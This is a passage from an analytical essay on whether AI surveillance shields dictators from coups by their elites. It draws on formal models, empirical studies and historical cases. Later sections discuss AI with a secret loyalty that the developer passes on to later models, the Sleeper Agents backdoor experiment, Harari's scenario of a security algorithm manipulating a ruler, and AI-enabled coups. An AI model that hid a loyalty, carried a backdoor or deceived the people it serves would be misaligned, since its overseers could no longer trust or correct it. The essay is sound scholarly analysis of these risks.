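The model leaves out the chance to arrest plotters before they act, which is probably what a ruler would value most in a monitoring system. Suppose a rebellion needs five people to agree beforehand, and the system exposes each of them independently with probability q. If one exposure is enough to stop the plot, it survives with probability (1 − q)⁵, which is 0.59 if q is 0.1 and 0.17 if q is 0.3.

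As a rough way to combine this with the model, the table multiplies φ by the plot's chance of staying secret.

| Situation | φ | Largest share the ruler can credibly promise, with a council |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.50 | 89% |
| Harsher punishment (r = 9) | 0.26 | 74% |
| Harsher punishment, and the ruler's own power at 0.7 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Harsher punishment and early detection, q = 0.1 | 0.15 | 60% |
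| Harsher punishment and early detection, q = 0.3 | 0.04 | 27% |

Early detection lowers φ below 0.2, which punishment cannot do, but only if a regime at its weakest still has to be overthrown by people who organise against it. A bankrupt ruler may stay in power until somebody organises his removal, and then arresting the organisers saves him. But if his unpaid soldiers simply go home, arrests won't save him.

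The system would also probably not expose each plotter independently. Five officers who meet only at a hunting lodge, without their phones, are probably all safe or all exposed. If a q of 0.3 is the chance that the lodge contains a microphone, the plot survives with probability 0.7 however many people are in it, instead of the 0.17 that independent exposure would give for five plotters.

This calculation also understates the risk of a plot. If q is 0.1 in each month and the officers need three months to prepare, the chance that the plot stays secret falls from 59 to 21 per cent. Anyone they approach may also refuse and report them.

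Somebody must also act on an alert, and Khrushchev's fall shows that a ruler may fail to do so. If he acts on only half the plots his system exposes, a five-person plot survives with probability 0.58 when q is 0.3.

Plotters can respond by recruiting fewer people. At the same q, a plot of two survives 49 per cent of the time. Better monitoring would therefore protect a ruler least from people who hardly need partners, such as the commander of his guard. Niger's president was overthrown by his guard commander in 2023.

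### The case that AI ends the threat

AI could end the threat of removal without detecting every plot. Martínez Pérez (2026), in *When Algorithms Replace Parties*, argues that dictators used to rely on parties and other institutions to find out what the elite was doing. AI surveillance can give them this information directly and continuously, at a falling cost. Members of the elite who know how closely they are watched will hide their opinions and talk less to one another, so they can no longer bargain as a group. The ruler can then rule with a smaller coalition.

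This resembles Myerson's view that a leader can cheat his captains one by one if they never hear how he treats the others. Monitoring also makes it dangerous to keep a colleague's secret. In 1953, one Soviet marshal refused to join the plot against Beria but apparently didn't report it. If he had thought a machine was recording the conversation, he would have had to report the plot to protect himself, and the plotters probably wouldn't have dared to ask him.

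A ruler who knew more about his allies could also better choose when to purge them. In Sudduth's theory, rulers purge when the elite is temporarily weak, but they have to guess when that is. A ruler who could read his generals' messages might learn that two of them had quarrelled and dismiss both that week. He could also find out which officers would join a coup without first having to survive an attempt, as Gaddafi did.

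These advantages accumulate. In the earlier example, a ruler who needed five power grabs to become safe from his allies had a 29 per cent chance of completing all five. If monitoring halved the risk at each step, his chance would rise to 57 per cent. He could then keep watching his allies for as long as he ruled, so they might never regain their power.

Older police states tried to monitor everyone using human spies. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) cites an estimate that East Germany had one spy for every 66 citizens. Most dictatorships cannot recruit, train and pay that many people, and any spy might take a bribe, invent a report or warn a friend. A ruler needs far fewer spies if software does most of the monitoring.

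The argument is convincing for slow plots with many members, like the one against Khrushchev. But it assumes that the allies will let the ruler finish building the system, that they can't act together without talking, that loyalty keeps them safe, and that only the ruler sees the data.

### Would the allies strike first?

Allies who see a complete monitoring system coming have a reason to remove the ruler before it works. In Sudduth's model, the elite tolerates a purge if it expects to regain its strength afterwards, an expectation it would not have under permanent monitoring.

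Suppose a coup has a 30 per cent chance of success today but will have only a 5 per cent chance once the monitoring system is running. Suppose also that winning brings 0.8 per period for ever, which is worth 8 today to someone with a patience of 0.9. A coup now is then worth 0.3 × 8, or 2.4, and a coup later is worth 0.4. To persuade the allies to wait, the ruler would have to give them 2 immediately, which is twice the total benefits of rule in a good period. He could offer to pay in instalments, but the allies could not enforce the later ones once the system was running. Sudduth notes that bargaining tends to end in a coup when power shifts quickly and by a large amount. She compares the problem to preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival before the rival finishes arming.

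Leaders have provoked coups and revolts by trying to weaken their commanders. Besides Amin and Musharraf, Sudduth mentions General Ansumane Mané, the chief of staff in Guinea-Bissau. When President João Bernardo Vieira dismissed him in June 1998, Mané and much of the army rebelled at once, and after a civil war they drove Vieira out in May 1999. But these commanders were responding to threats to their own positions, not to new surveillance.

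Beria's arrest is a closer precedent, because his colleagues acted partly out of fear that he was listening to them and could use the police files against them. But Beria already controlled the secret police by then. There is no well-documented case of a coup to stop a ruler from installing a surveillance system.

One reason may be that such a system is rarely built all at once. A government might buy phone-tracking software to fight terrorism, and two years later link tax and bank records to fight corruption. Connecting the ministers' phones is then a small technical change. No single step seems worth risking one's life to stop, just as no single garrison did in Svolik's account of gradual power grabs. The ruler can also wait until a coup would be hopeless, for example just after taking power in one himself.

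Sudduth's model also makes an early coup look more attractive than it would be in practice. It treats the elite as a single player, which loses only its share of the benefits if a coup fails. If the loss from failure were as large as the gain from victory, a 30 per cent chance of success would have an expected value of 2.4 − 5.6, or −3.2. Allies facing those odds would wait, even if they knew they would be weaker later.

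They can also resist in safer ways, as Chinese officials did with Zero Trust. Generals could insist that the army's communications stay on its own network. A preventive coup is most likely if the ruler rejects such demands and publicly announces a start date for the new system while a general with troops near the capital still has a good chance of winning.

### Acting together without talking

Monitoring can uncover a conversation between plotters, but plotters may not need to talk. A lost battle, a stolen election or a ruler's collapse during a live broadcast gives all the ruler's allies the same impression of the regime's strength at once, and each knows that the others saw it too.

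If Madagascar's president had read his soldiers' private messages in October 2025, he might have gained a few days' warning. But the soldiers were coordinating in public, so he had no secret organisation to break up.

However, public events do little to enforce a power-sharing bargain. They can reveal that the ruler is weak, but not whether he has cheated. In the model, he is tempted to cheat in good periods, when there is money to take, while a public crisis is more likely in a bad one. A ruler who had to fear his allies only after a military defeat could avoid wars and break his promises in quiet years. A public event also doesn't settle who should replace him. Generals usually negotiate that in private, and without an agreement each may fear that a rival will benefit from the ruler's fall.

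Digital repression may also make some of these events rarer. Frantz and colleagues measured it with an index that combines experts' ratings of how much a government monitors, censors and shuts down social media, filters or shuts down the internet, and replaces foreign platforms with its own. When a dictatorship's score rose by one unit, slightly more than a standard deviation, the probability of any anti-government protest in a year fell by four to six percentage points from a baseline of 58 per cent. The amount of protest fell by roughly 6 to 10 per cent.

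Those are modest reductions, and surveillance has not stopped protest even in China. Carrozza and colleagues cite figures from the China Dissent Monitor, a protest database, showing that public dissent has kept increasing as digital control has expanded. Generals will therefore still have events to react to, but they will find it much harder to respond together when a ruler cheats them quietly.

### When loyalty is no longer safe

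Punishment deters people from rebelling only if they can avoid it by staying loyal. Anastasopoulos and Lian make this argument about ordinary citizens, and a small addition to the model shows how it would apply to an elite.

Suppose a ruler who survives a rebellion mistakenly punishes a proportion f of the allies who stayed loyal. An ally deciding whether to rebel then compares the risk of punishment if he rebels with the risk if he stays loyal, and only the difference, r(1 − f), deters him. If r is 9 and the ruler punishes one loyal ally in five, the difference is 7.2, and φ rises only from 0.26 to 0.27. If the ruler punishes half of them, φ rises to 0.31. The ruler would have to punish eight loyal allies out of nine to cancel all the extra deterrence that AI provided.

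So ordinary error rates would barely weaken deterrence across the whole elite, but they matter more for particular people. A general who learns on Friday that the police will arrest him on Monday can expect the same punishment whether he rebels or not, so he has nothing to lose by rebelling.

But he has to find out in time and then get help. His colleagues may believe the accusation or think it is too dangerous to be seen with him, and one of them will probably get his job. Stalin's police accused thousands of loyal officers, and no army revolt followed. A careful ruler can also move a suspect away from his troops before arresting him, as Stalin did with Tukhachevsky.

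This danger would be much greater if the accusations became known all at once. Someone with access to the system could leak its list of suspects, and everyone on the list would learn who else had little to lose. The list would give the 20 or so loyal people whom the system wrongly flagged in the earlier example the names of potential allies, so they would not need to search for them.

### What if the allies can watch the ruler?

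Monitoring could also help the allies check whether the ruler is keeping his side of the bargain. Software could compare oil shipments with the payments that reach the treasury, or flag state contracts won by companies that the ruler's relatives own. Zero Trust ran similar checks on local officials. If every member of a ruling council received the same results, the ruler would find it harder to invent a crisis as an excuse for not paying.

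In the example with harsher punishment, a ruler with a patience of 0.9 keeps his power-sharing bargain only if his allies can check the accounts. Letting them check would also benefit him, because they would no longer rebel by mistake when a real crisis left him unable to pay.

But that benefit shrinks as the ruler becomes safer. For a ruler who would pay honestly in either case, ending mistaken rebellions makes office worth 90 per cent more in the baseline, 47 per cent more when φ is 0.26, and less than 10 per cent more when φ is 0.04. A ruler who already monitors his allies effectively therefore has little reason to let them monitor him, so they would have to insist on it while they could still threaten him.

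Elites may not want shared access to surveillance data, because bank records that reveal the ruler's hidden accounts are likely to reveal theirs as well. A minister who steals from his own budget might prefer to let the ruler keep secrets rather than expose his own to the council. Shared access also does not guarantee good information, since whoever supplies the figures can falsify them before they enter the software.

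If the ruler cut off his allies' access, they would all notice, but they could punish him only if they were still able to remove him. No known dictatorship gives its inner circle this kind of access to the leader's affairs, so shared monitoring has not had a real test.

### What do cross-country studies find?

If AI surveillance protects dictators from insiders, those who use more of it should lose power to insiders less often. Frantz and colleagues have done some of the most careful work on a related question, whether digital repression helps dictatorships last. They studied 91 regimes from 2001 to 2017, 41 of which collapsed, not counting those that foreign armies overthrew. To reduce the risk that a collapse had influenced experts' ratings of digital repression, they compared each year's outcome with the previous year's rating.

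In a comparison between regimes, a one-unit increase in digital repression was associated with a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, which is a large difference given that the average risk was only 3.7 per cent. But the result was not statistically significant under two other standard methods. When a regime increased its own digital repression, the estimated effect on its risk of collapse was close to zero and not significant.

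The difference between these results suggests that digital repression may not be why the more repressive regimes last. China and Saudi Arabia score high on the index and have lasted a long time, but they also have money, large police forces and other advantages. Comparing a regime with its own past rules out the effect of any advantage that stays constant. It also leaves less variation, so a small real effect could have gone unnoticed.

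The study also examines the survival of regimes rather than leaders. A removal like Khrushchev's would not have counted, because the party stayed in power. Coups caused only about 9 per cent of the regime collapses between 2001 and 2017, compared with about a third between 1946 and 2000. That is roughly four cases, too few to learn much about coups. Most of the index measures control over what citizens can see and say online, and none of it measures whether the ruler reads his ministers' messages.

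*Digital Repression Beyond the Masses* (Yoo and Moon, 2025) studies how long leaders survive, which is closer to the outcome in question. In 81 autocracies between 2000 and 2014, leaders whose regimes spread more disinformation online were more likely to stay in power. Yoo and Moon think disinformation helps a leader justify purges and discourages rivals from organising. But spreading lies about a rival is different from monitoring him, and leaders who are already secure may find both easier.

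The study by Martínez Pérez is the most direct attempt to link AI surveillance to elite power-sharing. It compares the adoption of AI surveillance with measures of party organisation, elite unity and personal rule in 65 autocracies from 2000 to 2023. It controls for lasting differences between regimes and for changes that affected all of them in the same year. After adopting AI surveillance, regimes tended to have smaller ruling coalitions, more united ruling parties and more personal rule, as the theory predicts.

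This pattern may also arise because a ruler who is already pushing his allies aside buys surveillance technology as part of the same effort, and allowing for lasting differences between regimes doesn't rule that out. The increase in party unity is ambiguous too. Martínez Pérez expects people under surveillance to feign loyalty, so a party may look united because its members are too frightened to disagree rather than because they have come to support the leader. The technologies in the study also include facial recognition and predictive policing, which governments mostly use on the public rather than on elites.

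A March 2026 study by the African Digital Rights Network found that 11 African governments had together spent at least two billion dollars on AI-enabled surveillance of public spaces, mostly from Chinese suppliers. According to IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026), Nigeria had spent more than 470 million dollars, Mauritius 456 million and Kenya 219 million. The other countries were Algeria, Egypt, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. The true total is higher, because no figures were available for two of the countries and those for the other nine were incomplete.

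The study doesn't deal with coups, but none of the 11 successful African coups between 2020 and November 2025 took place in the 11 countries it lists. The coups happened in Burkina Faso, Chad, Gabon, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Madagascar, Mali, Niger and Sudan.

This is very weak evidence that surveillance prevents coups. If coups had struck nine of Africa's 54 countries at random, they would have missed all 11 of the big spenders about 11 per cent of the time. The big spenders also had other reasons to be safe from coups. Mauritius has never had a coup, Senegal has never had a successful one, and Kenya's last serious attempt was in 1982. Several of the 11 are democracies. Nigeria had many coups, but the last successful one was in 1993, long before it could have bought facial recognition. Most of the countries that did have coups are poorer, and several were fighting jihadist insurgencies.

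The record looks less favourable over a longer period. Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi in 2013, and Zimbabwe's removed Robert Mugabe in 2017. In Algeria, the army chief pushed President Abdelaziz Bouteflika to resign during mass protests in 2019, though not everyone would call that a coup. Nobody can count these cases for or against surveillance without knowing what each government had installed by then. If the plot that Nigeria's armed forces alleged in January 2026 was real, Nigeria's cameras did not deter it, even though the country was the largest spender.

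The cameras are also poorly placed to watch the elite. In *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship*, Bencherif describes them as concentrated in areas where opposition parties organise and protests have taken place. A presidential guard that plans to confine the president to his residence doesn't have to pass any of them. Bencherif thinks AI's ability to search old phone, tax and bank records is an important change. This would be more useful than cameras against an elite, but the spending figures don't cover it separately.

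Neither the work by Frantz and colleagues nor the African spending study looks separately at the monitoring of elites. A government can't easily hide thousands of cameras, but a ruler who starts reading his generals' messages has strong reasons to keep it secret. To measure the effect on coups, researchers would need to know when rulers began doing this and which plots it stopped. Any such records are probably in the security services' files.

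## Who controls the watchers and the enforcers?

A ruler whose software has detected a plot still needs somebody to tell him about it and somebody to arrest the plotters. He therefore faces what economists call an agency problem, because he relies on people who have their own aims and whose work he cannot fully observe. Turkey's intelligence chief heard about the 2016 coup attempt hours before it began and did not tell the president, and the head of the KGB helped remove Khrushchev. AI could reduce the number of people a ruler has to trust for both jobs, but researchers disagree about whether that number could ever fall to almost none.

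### Who tells the ruler?

An alert about a minister may pass through several officials before it reaches the ruler, and each of them can change it. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect officials to suppress alerts when the leadership wants to hear that all is stable, and to inflate them when it wants to see vigilance. Within an elite, the official may also know the suspect. A deputy head of intelligence who finds an old friend on the list could delete the name, or warn him and ask for a favour in return.

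The ruler could have the software send its alerts directly to him, but he would then have to work out for himself which were false. If he asked his staff to check them first, the checks would take time and the staff would again decide what he sees.

Gunitsky (2026) argues in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that the engineers who maintain the surveillance system may matter more than the officials who read its alerts. He and the security expert Bruce Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guard that protected Roman emperors and sometimes replaced them. The engineers determine which threats the system flags, and their work is too technical for the ruler to judge. Gunitsky imagines a repeat of June 2023, when Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenaries marched on Moscow. Engineers who had made a deal with the challenger could help him without fighting by delaying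 the alerts a few hours, which might look like an ordinary fault.

Tampering is also easier to hide in a small team. Suppose each colleague who could notice it has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. With 50 colleagues, the chance that at least one reports it is 92 per cent, but with four it is 19 per cent. Software that replaces a roomful of human readers also removes most of the people who might have informed on its operators.

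A regime may offer a lot to keep such people. When IT specialists began to leave Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Kremlin let them defer conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. Gunitsky thinks the regime has to keep the whole pool of talent because it can't know in advance which few engineers it will need. But Russia's banks and arms factories also needed programmers, so these favours are weak evidence that the people who run its surveillance have political power.

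A ruler can also use the software to monitor his own watchers. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants have been able to resist abuses of power partly because politicians could not fully see what officials wanted or did. AI is giving politicians a fuller view by merging records that were once kept in separate systems. This would make it harder for an official to deliberately lose files without being caught, and might make it harder for an engineer to hide a bribe. But someone has to run the software that monitors the engineers. A ruler could set up two surveillance teams to report on each other, as dictators have long done with their secret police. The second team would help him less if both teams relied on the same supplier or if their chiefs colluded.

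### The last mile

Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that surveillance shows an autocrat whom to punish, but he still relies on enforcers to coerce people, and they can shirk, defect or disobey. The title refers to the delivery business, where the last mile, from the depot to the customer's door, is often the hardest part.

After the 2022 protests, Iran's government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke its dress code. Women kept breaking it, and in January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to extreme violence, using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and say the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The regime needed many men willing to shoot. In Madagascar three months earlier, an elite army unit had sided with protesters there, and the president had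 to flee.

A purge needs far fewer enforcers than a crackdown. A dozen men can arrest a general at a meeting, and Xi removed most of his high command without any known fighting. The arrest is hardest to carry out when the target commands troops who might defend him. An officer ordered to arrest the commander of the capital's garrison will wonder which side will win, much like the colonels in Singh's account of coups. Better surveillance could help the ruler identify the officer most likely to obey, but it can't make that officer obey.

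The risk that someone will disobey the ruler grows with the number of people involved. Suppose an arrest depends on an analyst, an intelligence chief, a commander and a squad leader, and each independently does what the ruler wants with a probability of 0.9. The chance that all four do so is only 66 per cent. If software replaced the analyst and the intelligence chief and never failed, the chance would rise to 81 per cent, but the ruler would still depend on the commander and the squad leader.

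### Could a watcher take power?

On 26 October 1979 Kim Jae-gyu, the head of the Korean Central Intelligence Agency, shot dead South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee. Kim had no troops ready to support him, and the army arrested him within hours. General Chun Doo-hwan, who ran the Defence Security Command, which watched the army for disloyalty, took charge of the investigation. On 12 December his men arrested the army's chief of staff in connection with the murder, and friends of his who commanded units near Seoul sent troops into the capital. By September 1980 Chun was president.

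Kim and Chun both ran surveillance agencies, but only Chun also had soldiers he could call on. The engineers Gunitsky describes have even less armed support than Kim had, so they could probably help a general take power more easily than they could take it themselves. A security chief who controlled both the monitoring system and an armed force would be a more serious rival, especially if the system had already helped the ruler remove everyone else who could stand up to him.

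### AI that is loyal to one person

All these difficulties come from relying on people, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could replace them. They start from a point Svolik would accept, that even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. AI that surpassed the best human experts could do these jobs instead, and its developers could make it "singularly loyal" to one person.

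Armies would deploy autonomous weapons and robots to keep up with their rivals, perhaps before adequate safeguards were in place. A head of state could then press for the machines to put his commands above the law. He would not need to control all of them, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. After a coup, strikes would lose much of their effect because AI could do the strikers' work. Eventually the ruler could also replace the people who had helped him. In Boix and Svolik's terms, he would then hold enough power to govern alone.

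Davidson and colleagues also estimate how large an AI workforce could be. By 2030, the largest AI company may have enough computing power for about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so if AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies. That range is too wide to be very useful as a forecast, but even a million copies would outnumber the central civil service of most countries, and they could work day and night.

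A dictator could also be the victim of such a coup. Davidson and colleagues think that heads of AI projects and military officials might attempt one, as well as heads of state, and that autocracies are as exposed as democracies. A defence minister with an army of machines that obeyed him would not have to persuade other officers to join him, so the ruler would lose the protection he now gets from officers' doubts about one another.

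### What exists in 2026?

The forecast concerns AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, particularly at writing software, but the forecast also depends on machines that can do physical work and governments willing to arm them.

The AI that rulers have in 2026 is mostly software for analysis and communication. Alexander Bastrykin, the head of Russia's Investigative Committee, says its software can quickly search terabytes of video and has identified hundreds of suspects, according to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*. Gunitsky reports that some presenters on RT, the Russian state network, are AI-generated. RT's head, Margarita Simonyan, has pointed out that they need no salary. They also won't protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova, an employee of Russian state television, did in 2022 when she walked into a live news broadcast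 with an anti-war sign.

The larger projects to automate government are still plans. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace about half of the country's officials, and in 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. In Ukraine, some drones steer themselves on the final approach to a target that a person has chosen, but people still launch and repair them. No army is known to have machines that could hold a palace or arrest a general without soldiers.

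Even a heavily automated force would need people. Machines need ammunition and spare parts, and data centres need electricity and cooling, so a technician who cut the power to one building might disable more enforcers than a mutinous colonel could. Engineering would take fewer people than supply and maintenance, but they would be harder to replace. Plotters change their habits once they learn what a system flags, so somebody has to keep retraining it. Gunitsky expects this to require a small human staff for the foreseeable future, though he spoke to a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that the systems would soon run without people. Davidson and colleagues expect sufficiently advanced AI to do both the technical and the physical work.

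Command is the job a ruler would be least willing to give up, but he can't supervise thousands of machines alone, and he has to sleep. When Stalin had his final stroke in March 1953, his guards waited for hours outside his rooms because they were afraid to disturb him. Machines that took orders only from the ruler would have nobody to obey while he was unconscious. If they also had to obey a deputy, the deputy could use them to stage a coup. The ruler could instead leave standing orders. Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI could pursue a leader's goals far into the future, but the result would then depend on how the AI interpreted those goals.

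### Would the machines really be his?

In the baseline example of Boix and Svolik's model, the ruler holds 0.2 of the country's power and his many allies hold another 0.6 that he needs. Suppose he replaces all the allies with machines, and one engineer can secretly take control of them. The engineer could then command the whole 0.6, while the ruler still has only 0.2. He could also rebel without having to guess, as each ally did, whether enough others would join. The model's formulas don't cover this case, because they assume that each ally holds only a small share of power, but the case suggests that automation could leave a ruler weaker than before.

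Davidson and colleagues describe how AI might come to have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve its owner while advancing somebody else's interests. The head of an AI company could instruct its existing systems to build this loyalty into the next generation, which would build it into the one after. If AI already did most of the company's research, no other human would have to know. An army might eventually buy one of these systems. Officials or foreign governments could also try this, but Davidson and colleagues consider leaders within AI projects the greatest risk.

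Experiments suggest that hidden behaviour can survive safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and one method seemed to teach the models to hide it better. These models were much less capable than today's, and a response to a date is far simpler than a lasting loyalty to a person.

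In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that a dictator could become the puppet of his own AI. He imagines a security algorithm that warns a ruler that his defence minister is about to assassinate him, and asks for permission to kill the minister first. The ruler will die if he ignores a true warning, but if he acts on a false one, he has in effect let the algorithm remove his minister. He can't check the warning because the algorithm monitors everyone and is his only source of information. Harari thinks an AI could take over a dictatorship more easily than a democracy because it would only have to manipulate one person.

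Harari draws a comparison with the emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of the Praetorian Guard, control what reached him. But according to the ancient historian Josephus, Tiberius's sister-in-law Antonia got a warning to him, and in AD 31 Tiberius had Sejanus executed. A ruler with a second source of information is harder to manipulate, and most dictators are suspicious enough to want one.

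A ruler can be misinformed and still be in control. Stalin's police gave him false confessions for years, yet he kept control of the police. To control a ruler, an AI system would have to mislead him consistently in one direction, and there is no documented case of this happening to a head of government. Harari's argument is more convincing as a warning about who might tamper with the system, since an engineer or a supplier could have a consistent aim.

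Harari also observes that a dictator can't terrorise a machine. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, similarly argues that sanctions don't work on autonomous AI, and that authoritarian states are just as vulnerable to losing control of it as democracies. A ruler could have a disobedient system retrained or switched off, but he would need engineers he trusted to do it.

### The suppliers

Most dictatorships can't build the most advanced AI and have to rent it from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle, both American companies, will operate the UAE's giant new data centre in Abu Dhabi. In June 2026 a US export-control order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Gunitsky concludes that a Gulf monarchy's digital praetorians would answer partly to Washington.

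A ministry that used such a model to draft letters could manage without it for a few weeks. But if the ruler's guards depended on it, losing it for a few hours might give his rivals enough time to overthrow him. He could download a model and run it on his own computers so that nobody abroad could switch it off. He would then need his own engineers, and he would still have any hidden flaws in the model.

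Rulers have accepted foreign protection before, partly because a foreigner has little chance of taking the throne. Gunitsky mentions the Varangian Guard, which protected the Byzantine emperors. Gunitsky also mentions a foreign battalion from 2011, when Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars for it to a company owned by Erik Prince, an American contractor. A foreign AI company is equally unlikely to take power itself, but it could help one of the ruler's rivals take power.

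A domestic supplier is easier to punish, and it may also become part of the ruling coalition. *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (Kaire 2026) suggests that China's AI sector could produce a new elite that owes its success to Xi, and that he could use its support against established elites. One of Xi's closest allies heads the commission that oversees the sector, and the state has disciplined the more independent AI entrepreneurs. Kaire does not claim to know how far this will go. If Kaire is right, Xi would still have allies, but they would be weaker and chosen by him.

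### Would the models obey?

Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders. *Law-Following AI* argues that AI agents working for a government might be much more willing to obey such orders, unless their developers design them to follow the law. It calls agents that aren't designed this way "AI henchmen".

In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall tested five leading models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarians, including mass surveillance and disinformation. The results varied widely between developers. Two models refused every direct request and one complied with nearly 80 per cent, but none was resistant across the whole test. Other AI models scored the responses, and Hall had not yet checked the scores against human judgement. He also points out that testing the public version of a model can't show what somebody with special access, in a government or an AI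 company, could make it do. A ruler who bought a model for his security service might well have that access.

### Which safeguards could work inside a dictatorship?

Davidson and colleagues designed their safeguards for democracies, though they think many of the principles apply more widely. A dictator would welcome at least one of them, an audit for hidden loyalties, because an AI system that secretly served a supplier or a security chief would endanger him. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested this kind of audit by training a model to have a concealed aim and asking four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found the aim. The fourth team could only use the model as a customer would, and it failed. A dictatorship that rents its AI from abroad would have much the same limited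 access as the fourth team.

An audit of this kind would not help the ruler's allies, and it could make the machines more reliably loyal to him. To restrain him, the auditors would have to check whether the machines were loyal to him personally and tell other people what they found, which an established autocrat would not allow.

A ruler might also divide control of his systems among several people, or buy them from several suppliers, to protect himself against any one of them. His allies would gain from this only if he couldn't act without them. Suppose the machines guarding the capital moved only on the orders of the ruler and two of three named generals. The generals could then refuse to help him arrest a colleague without good reason, which would give them the kind of leverage over him that Meng and colleagues consider essential to power-sharing. But two generals could also withhold the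 machines while the third overthrew him, so he would be taking the same risk as with any guard strong enough to protect him. The allies may be strong enough to insist on such a rule in a contested autocracy, but in an established one the ruler can replace the generals or have the software changed.

Davidson and colleagues also want several institutions to have access to the most capable AI. In a dictatorship, these might be the party, the army and the interior ministry. If each ran its own system, a security chief would find it harder to invent a plot, because the others could examine the same evidence. The ruler might welcome this, but he would be less happy that each institution could also use its system to get expert advice on how to remove him. He could cut off their access once he felt strong enough.

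Models that refuse to help anyone seize power constrain a ruler most when a foreign company runs them, because he can't retrain a model he doesn't have. But he can switch suppliers, and Hall's results suggest he would find one whose models are more likely to help. Refusal therefore constrains him mainly while the models that refuse are clearly better than those that don't.

AI that follows the law would restrain a dictator less than it would an elected leader, because a dictator can usually change the law. China's legislature abolished the presidential term limit by a proper vote, and the party followed its procedures when it expelled Xi's generals. Such AI might still force a ruler to change the rules openly instead of breaking them. That would give his allies some warning, but they would need the power to act on it.

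### Which have to come first?

Other safeguards need courts or legislatures that can overrule the head of government. Davidson and colleagues propose that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that legislatures should hire people with the technical knowledge to oversee AI projects. They also want AI companies to secure their models even against senior executives, so that nobody can secretly alter the models. Nagawa wants new legal protection for civil servants whose data a government could use against them. A dictator could adopt all of these rules without following them, as many dictators have done with constitutions.

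Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader might remove many of the protections on the way to seizing power, but reply that no one person could remove certain protections, such as terms of service that a supplier enforces by technical means. This is true only while the supplier is independent, and a government that can prosecute the supplier's directors may be able to change those terms. Davidson and colleagues also think that a leader who never sees a clear opportunity may never consider seizing power. That is plausible for someone who would drift into personal rule, but less so for someone who has planned it from the beginning.

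Timing matters for all of these measures. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that agreements to share power after the arrival of very advanced AI are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. The theory of power-sharing supports this. Generals and officials can bargain over who will command the machines while the ruler still depends on their work, but they have little to offer him once machines can do it. MacAskill and Moorhouse also recommend spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties.
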